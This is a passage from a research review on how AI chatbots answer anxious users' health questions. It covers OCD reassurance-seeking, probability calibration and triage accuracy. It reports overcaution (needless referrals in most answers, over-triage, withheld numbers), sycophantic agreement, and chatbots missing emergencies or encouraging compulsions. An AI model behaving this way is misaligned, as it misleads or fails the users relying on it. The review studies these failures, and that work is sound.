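A single reply can't show how a chatbot responds when someone keeps asking. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated whole conversations, using one language model to play a vulnerable user and another to score the chatbot's replies. Each simulated user had one of five problems: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (a fear of being abandoned). Each also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance, having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and told the model playing the user to try to get unsafe replies.

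Chatbots behaved least worryingly with users who had OCD, except when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky. Of all the aims users had, seeking reassurance led to the least worrying behaviour. Problems with OCD users tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance rather than open encouragement of harm, and they built up gradually over the conversation. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

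The two studies measure different things, so these results may not be as encouraging as they look beside Wang's. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored OCD on the same scale as psychosis and mania, where a chatbot may confirm a delusion or help with a reckless plan. Repeatedly telling someone that their headache is harmless looks mild by comparison, even if it feeds the disorder. Ten turns is also short compared with the hours that some people spend asking for reassurance every night. Wang counts chatbot behaviours that theory predicts will be harmful, but has no evidence of how they affected users.

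The scoring in the larger study is better tested. Twenty-seven clinicians rated samples of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated slightly better with the automated judge's (0.49) than with each other's (0.41). Both correlations are modest, and the second suggests that clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is worrying.

One experiment in the study supports getting an early answer right. The researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. For at least the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less worrying on a ten-point scale. The experiment covered all kinds of simulated users, so the effect in OCD alone could be larger or smaller.

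### What users describe

Real users describe both too much reassurance and sudden refusals from chatbots. Barkhuff read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit community for people with OCD, and 31 described compulsions involving AI. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed things to them or let them make decisions. One person started with homework help and ended up asking what to wear and eat.

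Several users had moved their questions from people to a chatbot. One joked that their friends probably thought they were getting better, because the friends no longer heard the questions. Another said that Google also gave reassurance, but ChatGPT was harder to stop using because it could address the specifics. These accounts fit the theory that a chatbot's patient, precise answers are harder to give up than a tired relative's. They also suggest that families and therapists may not notice the problem, since users now ask in private.

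Some people see AI answers without asking for them. One person said that the AI answers above search results led them into a new obsession, which they then wanted reassurance about.

Chatbots were inconsistent about when to stop giving reassurance. One user reported that ChatGPT refused to answer any more reassurance questions and kept refusing. Another said that AI had encouraged them to carry out compulsions. The posts date from 2021 to 2026, so these could be different models, or the same model on different days. A third user said that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of a spiral, and expected other members to disapprove.

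Barkhuff coded the posts alone and reworded every quotation to protect the writers' privacy. People also tend to post when something has gone wrong, so the study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. People without OCD also have conversations that go in circles. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users often ask for the same information repeatedly, especially about ambiguous problems such as mental health.

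None of this shows that chatbots make people more anxious about their health. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no direct evidence of this yet. People who were already becoming more anxious may simply ask chatbots questions more often.

### Does training on human approval explain it?

Many researchers blame sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Preference training, which uses people's ratings of replies, can encourage it. Pan and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model may also abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was too agreeable.

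There is good reason to expect this training to go wrong with anxious people in particular, because someone who rates a reply straight after reading it can only report how it feels at that moment. The English gastroscopy patients would have given their doctor almost perfect ratings in the consulting room, but the most anxious third were worried again within a day. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to produce relief, whether or not it lasts.

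Sycophancy can explain both frightening and reassuring replies to an anxious user, so neither kind of reply is evidence of it. If a user writes "I'm sure this is a tumour, please tell me it isn't", a sycophantic model could frighten them by agreeing with their belief or reassure them by granting their request.

The aneurysm study is a cleaner test of whether models tell frightened patients what they want to hear, because each frightened group had a clear preference. The models advised against treatment 118 times for patients who feared treatment and 119 times for calm patients. They recommended treatment 71 times for patients who feared leaving the aneurysm untreated and 74 times for calm patients. ChatGPT did recommend treatment slightly more often to the second frightened group than to calm patients (32 times versus 29), and Claude's shift away from recommending treatment could count as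 a partial concession to the first. Overall, the models did not simply side with the patient's fear, although Narayan and colleagues describe their results as sycophancy.

Guo and colleagues suggest instead that developers have trained models too hard to avoid harm and worry about liability for bad advice. A model that can't reliably tell dangerous cases from harmless ones will also miss fewer dangerous ones if it treats more cases as dangerous. This explanation fits the unnecessary medical visits and the excess urgency better than sycophancy does. It also better fits the missing numbers in Jackson and colleagues' study, since a frightened person who asks what "rare" means would presumably be pleased to get an answer.

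An AI's answer can also reflect the user's fear even if the model was not trained on human approval. Guo and colleagues describe how AI search tools gathered different sources depending on whether the user asked why something was safe or why it was dangerous. The tool looks for pages that match the question, so a question about why something is dangerous brings up frightening pages. White and Horvitz found much the same problem in ordinary search.

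All of these causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between companies. GPT-5.4 invited further discussion in 91% of its replies to Wang's prompts and Gemma in 1%, a gap that seems too wide to result only from people's general preference for agreement. Narayan and colleagues attribute Claude's hedging to the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, and the other models' behaviour partly to human feedback. These explanations are guesses, because the researchers compared finished products that differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer would have to ask one model the same calm and anxious questions before and after that stage. None of these studies did this, and outsiders usually can't, because companies rarely release the earlier version.

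Developers may be able to change this behaviour without first settling its cause. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 models in conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. The models did worst at knowing when not to give advice, and GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale. A single instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, so the model could hold back but didn't by default. Similarly, when Jackson and colleagues added an instruction to give a number, models that had almost always withheld one provided it.

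## Can a model's very small probabilities be trusted?

To tell a user how likely a danger is, whether with a number or with "almost certainly not", a chatbot needs a sound estimate of the risk. It has to find the right base rate, adjust it to the person asking, and express the result without overstating or understating it. A model can do one of these well and another badly. It might know the base rate for an ordinary headache but overlook the numb hand the user mentioned, or estimate the risk correctly and then describe it as "possible".

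### Where the number comes from

A language model writes a probability the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Researchers call a probability stated in the answer a *verbalised probability*, to distinguish it from the scores the model computes internally for each word it might write next. Those scores measure how likely a word is to come next, and *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues that this differs from a patient's chance of having a disease.

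Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared such counts with stated probabilities. The counts were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, but the stated probabilities were better for GPT-5.4-nano. Counting is of little use for very small probabilities, because the smallest nonzero share that a hundred runs can produce is 1%. Counting also measures how much the model's answers vary, which needn't match how many people have tumours.

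Models tend to state probabilities as round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer knowledge and maths questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. The models still tended to give round numbers when the researchers used unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

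These ratings concern quiz answers, but the same habit would distort very small risks the most. A scale of whole percentages has no value between 0% and 1%. Rounding up to 1% would make the headache's risk ten times too high and the flight's risk 137,000 times too high. Rounding either down to 0% would imply a certainty that nobody has. A chatbot that can write "1 in 13.7 million" isn't limited to whole percentages, but it may still favor familiar numbers.

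### Why the usual scores miss the error

A safe landing does not show whether the traveller's risk was 1 in 13.7 million or 1 in 100. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basic difficulty in checking probabilities, since each real case has only one outcome. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains the common measures. *Expected calibration error* sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0% to 10%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *AUROC* measures only how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't, so a model that made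 every risk ten times too high could still get a perfect score. Many researchers also use the *log score*, measured in nats, which penalises a forecast according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and the model gives it as 1 in 100. Compared with a forecaster who knows the true risk, the model's expected Brier penalty is the square of the difference:

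(0.01 − 0.0001)² = 0.000098, or about 0.0001

The expected log penalty is

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.01) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.99) = −0.00046 + 0.00995 ≈ 0.0095 nats

The table compares this error with three others.

| True probability | Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
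| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The Brier score penalises giving a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads a hundred times as heavily as overstating a danger a hundredfold. The log score penalises the coin error only twice as heavily as the overstated danger. It also penalises understating a danger nearly four times as heavily as overstating it by the same factor, whereas the Brier score penalises both errors equally.

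A model's calibration error can be close to zero even when its small probabilities are badly wrong. If half of its questions concern a risk of 1 in 10,000, the other half concern a risk of 2%, and it always answers 1%, its average forecast is 1% and the events happen 1.005% of the time. The measured error is almost zero, but half of the users were given a risk a hundred times too high. Dai and colleagues note that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone the average rate. A chatbot that did this with headaches would be well calibrated, but it would tell people who also had weakness that they were as safe as everyone else with a headache.

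*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists three requirements for a better score. It should be able to penalise overestimates and underestimates differently, give extra weight to the smallest probabilities, and still work when the estimate is exactly zero, unlike scores that take the logarithm of the estimate. The paper is about the chance that a model produces a rare harmful output, but the requirements apply equally to medical risks.

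The choice of score can even reverse a conclusion. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on forecasting quantities that grow ever faster and may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial markets. More capable models made worse forecasts because they set the top of the likely range too high. A score based on a single conventional threshold did not capture this error, and by that score the more capable models looked better.

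Most developers don't publish even the ordinary measures of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-4 report did include some, and they showed that training on human feedback had made the model's calibration worse.

### How many cases a test would need

A direct test would collect many cases in which a model gave a very small probability and count how often the feared thing was true. If none of *n* people has a tumour, the *rule of three* says that we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3/*n*. The rule follows from asking how high the risk could be if a run of *n* cases without a tumour still had a 5% chance of occurring. For a risk of 1 in 10,000,

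(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000

It takes about 30,000 cases without a single event to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, about 3,000 for a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about 41 million boardings for the flight. If an event does occur, more cases are needed, and this is likely even when the risk is below the target. If the true risk were 1 in 20,000, half the target, 30,000 cases would be free of events only about 22% of the time.

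Existing forecasting tests are too small to check very small probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on 1,367 real events, 76% of them in sport. Even if all these events had been very unlikely and none had happened, the result would have shown only that their average probability was below about 1 in 450.

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using cases where they already know the probability. Dai and colleagues built simulated worlds, including one of companies that may default on their debts, calculated the exact probability for each case, and compared 16 models' estimates with it. Their three sample cases have probabilities of 86%, 76.5% and 12.3%, so this does not yet test rare events, though the same method could. For real illnesses, researchers can use a good published base rate in place of an exact probability.

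### The evidence on medical risks below 1%

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether language models accurately estimate medical base rates, or the rates of other everyday dangers, below 1%. The closest test is *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), in which Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 five short cases 100 times each and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges drawn from research. In two of the cases, the reference figures were below or around 1%.

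| Case | Reference | GPT-4 (median) | Clinicians (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before a test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a negative test | below 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, before a test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a negative test | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-4 overestimated all these risks. It did better than the clinicians on breast cancer, where its first estimate was three to five times too high and theirs about twenty times too high. (The paper gives the middle half of GPT-4's answers there as 2% to 2%, which can't be right if the median was 1%.) The urinary case was partly a trick question, because it described an infection when the patient had only harmless bacteria in the urine. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 did not.

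In the same results, an error can look small or large depending on how researchers report it. GPT-4's average error in estimating the probability of breast cancer before the test was small in absolute terms, at 1.2 percentage points, but it was 466% relative to the true risk.

Newer models may do much better, but the most relevant recent studies don't show that they do. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models to estimate real-world quantities in fields such as health care and finance. The models' estimates were about as informative as five samples of the actual data, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Data from five patients would be almost useless for estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000, though the comparison may not hold for rare events. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimate how often AI agents succeed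 at cybersecurity tasks. It describes the estimates as well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That description is fair for success rates, but even an error of 1.6 points is sixteen times the 1 in 1,000 risk in the headache example.

A model's errors probably also depend on how much people write about a disease. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that a language model working alone did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, partly because it gave too much probability to diseases that appear often in medical texts. Brain tumours are rare among people with headaches but prominent in what people write about headaches, so a model could easily overestimate their probability.

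A proper test would take little effort. Researchers could collect a few hundred published base rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million, ask each model for them in both calm and anxious wording, and record the factor by which each answer was wrong. An answer of 1 in 100 for a risk of 1 in 10,000 would count as a hundredfold error, even though the two differ by less than one percentage point. Researchers would need to count answers of exactly zero separately. The test would show whether models can find the figure, which is the easiest of the three abilities to check.

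### Adjusting the figure to the person

Models can do the arithmetic when someone supplies all the numbers. One of Rodman and colleagues' cases was a pure statistics problem whose correct answer was 2%. GPT-4 got it right, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models on similar problems, such as a condition that affects 1% of people and a test that detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has an 8.3% chance of having the condition. Models made almost no errors when the prompt told them to calculate in short steps. The lowest base rate in these problems was 1%.

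Most users don't supply such numbers, so the model has to judge how much a new fact matters. GPT-4 did this badly in 2023. After a positive test for poor blood supply to the heart, it put the chance of disease at 69%, but the reference range was 2% to 11%. Clinicians were about as far off, at 70%.

More recent evidence covers the direction of the adjustment but not its size. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang asked models in 15 set-ups how likely an everyday statement was, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The correct size of the shift is unknown, because the people who labelled the added sentences recorded only whether each one made the statement more or less likely.

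The size of the shift matters for the headache. Weakness raises the risk from 0.1% to 4.4%, a 44-fold increase but a shift of only 4.3 points. A shift of 16 points would make the estimate nearly four times too high. Jhang also found that estimates moved less in 13 of the 15 set-ups when the new sentence began "Someone said that". A chatbot might therefore give too little weight to "my wife says my speech is slurred", even though other people often notice slurred speech before the speaker does.

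An even bigger problem is a symptom that the chatbot never hears about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user has some weakness and hasn't mentioned it. The risk is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.4% = 0.53%, or about 1 in 190

If asking about weakness cuts that 10% to 1%, the estimated risk falls to about 1 in 700. Asking this improves the estimate far more than adding a decimal place to the base rate would.

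This calculation also helps explain why a chatbot that gets 1% of its facts wrong can sometimes be believed when it puts a risk below 1%. A mistake matters only to the extent that the danger is greater when the chatbot is mistaken. Missing a symptom can mean that the true risk is 44 times higher, whereas the true risk of a plane accident is still tiny if the chatbot misquotes the statistics.

The objection is stronger when the model warns of a danger. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, shows that if a model wrongly reports an event 1% of the time, most of its reports of a rare event will be false. Among 100,000 people with a headache and no other symptoms, about 100 have a tumour. A model that caught every tumour but wrongly flagged 1% of the other people would produce 100 correct warnings and 999 false ones. A user who received a warning would have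 only a 9% chance of having a tumour.

### Putting the estimate into words

A model can have a sound estimate and still describe it with the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested for this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* by giving nine models simulated forecasts. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities for an event, such as a flood, a cancer or a win at gambling. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

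The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its phrases kept the forecasts in the right order, and took off points for phrases it never used. They call this score calibration, but a model could score well even if all its phrases were too strong, as long as their order was right.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always used the same phrase for the same forecast. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. Measured against the phrases' established meanings, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average and the weaker models by 24 to 41. Every model tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point.

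GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how much data the forecast was based on. Giving them the key figures instead of a list of 100 numbers didn't help, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the phrase.

That result is a little unfair to the models because the score measured uncertainty by the amount of data. A model could reasonably judge uncertainty by how widely the 100 numbers were spread, and for the same amount of data, forecasts near 50% spread more widely than forecasts near 5%. GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 when scored by spread, still far below its result for likelihood.

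This weakness affects the full answer to the headache question, which has to separate doubt about whether the user has a tumour from doubt about the estimate. If a model calls every estimate "somewhat certain", users can't tell which figures come from a study of tens of thousands of patients and which are guesses. The likelihood results are less relevant to that answer because the lowest forecast in the experiment was 5%, fifty times the tumour risk in the headache question, so nobody has tested how these models would word a very small probability.

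*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into whole numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher numbers than people did. For "possible", the models' average was about 51, against about 37 for people.

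If a model also uses words this way when it writes, a reader will take "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance than the model's own estimate, which is falsely reassuring when the subject is side effects or tumours. The gap seemed about two percentage points wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this suggestive at most. The argument also assumes that a model starts with a number and then picks a word to match, but it may well write "unlikely" without having produced any number. The gap also varies by word, and models put "rare" at 4.2% on average, which is lower than most people put it.

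Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. An average error of 4.5 points is good enough for a weather forecast, but it is 45 times the headache's risk. The test again used a whole-number scale, which allowed no values between 0 and 1.

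In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded which hedging words GPT-4o used when answering science questions, then calculated the number for each word that best predicted whether the answer was correct. The number for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the number for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92.

Those numbers probably reflect the quiz more than what the words mean to the model. "Likely" came out at exactly zero, which can't be what the word ordinarily means. Several unrelated words also share the same value, as one would expect if the model had used each of them only a few times. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the study shows that a model's "very likely" can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, so a user shouldn't assume that the phrase reflects a measured success rate.

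### What would make the numbers better

The most promising way to make a very small probability more trustworthy is to take it from a published source and cite it. The chatbot then doesn't have to produce the number from memory, and the user can check it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, warns that searching the open web exposes a model to fabricated or poor evidence. Restricting the model to vetted sources reduces that danger, though the information may be less up to date. This is a minor drawback for headaches, because their base rates change slowly.

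Looking something up still requires judgement. A model that searches for "headache brain tumour percentage" could easily find 23%, which is the share of tumour patients whose first symptom is a headache, rather than the share of people with headaches who have a tumour. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill, choosing the right medical calculator for a patient. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, was right on 66% of 100 questions, and two human annotators averaged 79.5%. Newer models are probably better at this, but the citation should still name the group that the figure describes.

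A range or an upper bound is the best choice when studies disagree or don't quite fit the person. Published estimates of the chance of a tumour in someone whose only symptom is a headache run from about 0.08% to 0.28%, depending partly on age, so the chatbot could say "at most about 3 in 1,000". That is a tenth of the British threshold for an urgent scan, and the advice is the same anywhere in the range. Upper bounds are also easier to establish. A thousand headache cases without a tumour would be enough to support this one. The bound should be as tight as the evidence allows, since a frightened person who reads "less than 1%" may remember 1%.

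The range should come from studies, not from the model's guesses. In Jhang's base-rate problems, asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised their average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Averaging guesses is especially risky for small probabilities because the highest guess largely determines the result. The average of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value.

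Developers can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. If events given a 20% chance happened only 10% of the time, the correction lowers later forecasts of 20%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) proposes such a method because models' stated forecasts are often overconfident, and the review of forecasting agents notes that these corrections can work better than retraining a model to forecast. But correcting forecasts for a risk of 1 in 10,000 again requires outcomes from tens of thousands of cases. Duan and colleagues' best corrected results still had an average calibration error of 2.8 percentage points.

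Another approach is to train the model to use words that match its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that generates many answers to the same question, measures how well they agree, and trains the model to use a hedging phrase that people associate with that level of confidence. This could reduce the mismatch that Petridis and colleagues found, and it might teach a model to express its doubts with more than a few moderate phrases. But it can't correct a wrong estimate. If a model's answers all wrongly put the risk of a tumour at 1%, the training would teach it to state that figure with confidence, because the answers agree.

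## What mistakes cost: missed illness and withheld answers

A chatbot can estimate a risk correctly, describe it well and still reassure people who are ill. Suppose a million people ask about a headache that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a tumour, and the chatbot tells each of them "almost certainly not". That answer is well calibrated, but about 1,000 of the people who read it have a tumour. The opposite mistake is to withhold a plain answer from someone who wanted one. This does each person far less harm, perhaps a lost night's sleep or an unnecessary appointment, but it could happen to the other 999,000.

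### Why warning signs work better than alarm

If an AI system sounded worried in every answer to protect the 1,000, all million people would get the same warning, so it couldn't help any of them work out which group they were in. The warning would protect nobody if people learned to ignore it. If everyone acted on it, doctors would scan 1,000 people for each tumour they found.

Warning signs are much more common in people who have a tumour than in those who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,000 people with a tumour develop a sign on the chatbot's list over the next few weeks, and so do 1% of the others. About 10,500 people would then contact a doctor, and roughly 1 in 21 of them would have a tumour, which is above the British threshold for an urgent scan. The 500 people with a tumour but no sign would depend on the time limit in the chatbot's answer. A GP who heard their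 story on the first night wouldn't normally have arranged an urgent scan either, so it is fairer to compare the chatbot with a good doctor than with a perfect test.

Scanning everyone would also do harm. A 2009 meta-analysis by Zoe Morris and colleagues found an unexpected abnormality in about 1 in 37 people who had a brain MRI without neurological symptoms. At that rate, a million scans would find about 27,000 of these abnormalities. Many would be harmless, but each could lead to more scans, an operation or years of worry. Someone who already fears a tumour would find it especially hard to live with a small spot that doctors want to monitor.

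Needless visits affect other patients too. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research that links crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes. Software can add to the crowding by rating too many people urgent. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, 2,274 stable adults who had walked into an emergency department used an app that was not a language model. The app rated 83.6% of them urgent, while trained staff rated 54.4% urgent.

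### Emergencies that chatbots missed

Chatbots' caution doesn't catch emergencies reliably enough to justify these harms. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

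In emergencies, it chose too low a level of urgency 33 times out of 64 (51.6%), which is called *under-triage*. It also *over-triaged* 64.8% of people who could have stayed at home, sending them to a doctor, though none to an emergency department. That rate was 95.3% when these people described only their symptoms, without test results or examination findings, as most people who ask at midnight would.

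The 51.6% comes from just four cases covering two illnesses, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 answers about stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot alone.

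*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged, meaning they recommended less urgent care than was needed, 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when they replied in their own words to a message written as a patient would write it, and 21% when they had to answer that message with a single letter.

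All the missed emergencies in the free-text replies were classed as "24 to 48 hours." But in the two cases that produced most of them, the replies told patients to see someone the same day and usually explained when to go to the emergency department. Across all the cases, 60% of free-text replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that reduces such a reply to one level of urgency can therefore count good safety-netting as a missed emergency. These results don't show whether ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region, where it wasn't available.

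Newer chatbots still miss emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three of them 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which called for immediate emergency care (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 8% of those 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%. Lung specialists marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers also asked every question again in a new chat, and the two replies were not clinically consistent for 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the chatbot. An anxious person who asks twice may therefore get conflicting answers, which could add to their worry.

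Chatbots did somewhat better with mental health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%) understated the urgency, while 97% of all errors overstated it. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 of those answers, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed any of the mistakes.

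### The same headache, two answers

All of those tests gave the chatbot a complete, orderly account of the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people describe the problem. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used their usual methods at home, mostly web searches.

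When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a condition.

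Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the models also responded inconsistently. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

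The trial used models from 2024, and its participants were imagining an illness, so they may have been less careful than a frightened person would be. The gap between how the models performed alone and how they performed with users is still the best evidence that a chatbot needs to ask about warning signs before it reassures anyone.

### What extra caution buys

Hua and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 11 models. They used 269 patient messages, some of which left out facts a doctor would need. A model "missed care" if it did not refer a patient who needed a professional. It recommended "unnecessary care" if it sent someone to a professional when it should have suggested self-care or asked a question first. The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction telling the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows the results for four of the models.

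| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

For GPT-5.5, the instruction looks well worth adding. In this test, 146 of the 269 messages came from patients who needed a professional, so it prevented about 26 misses and added only 17 unnecessary referrals. But if only 1 in 100 users needed a professional, the same change would add about 77 unnecessary referrals for every miss it prevented. That trade-off might be acceptable for catching meningitis but not for catching something that could wait a month.

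Tests of chatbots often include a far higher proportion of sick people than real use does, so they understate the downsides of caution. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

Asking a question before answering could reduce both errors, but models usually don't. When a message was too vague to act on, the 11 models asked for the missing information 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% of the time with it. Hua and colleagues capped replies at about 225 words, which may have cut off questions that came at the end.

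### "See a doctor" in nearly every answer

People who want a plain answer often get a referral instead. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. A doctor and a psychologist had rated the urgency of each question, and GPT-4o rated the strongest disclaimer or referral in each of the 908 answers.

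The model advised seeing a professional in 97% of its answers, at least if symptoms continued or got worse, and its advice was stronger for more urgent questions. Only 15 of the 213 answers that told people to seek care urgently were replies to low-urgency questions, so an urgent referral did help distinguish more urgent questions from less urgent ones.

An ordinary referral was much less informative. The published counts imply that models told people to see a professional, without a condition such as "if it gets worse", in at least 57% of their answers to low-urgency questions. The raters thought online advice was enough at first for these questions. Users who are told to see a doctor whether or not they need one can't learn from that advice whether they do. These models are now old, and the study did not check whether the advice was correct.

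None of these studies measured how much sleep worried people lose, or how many more questions they ask, when a chatbot withholds an answer. The figures for unnecessary care include only people whom a chatbot sent for care, not those who stayed at home and kept asking it questions.

### Can a chatbot recognise compulsive asking?

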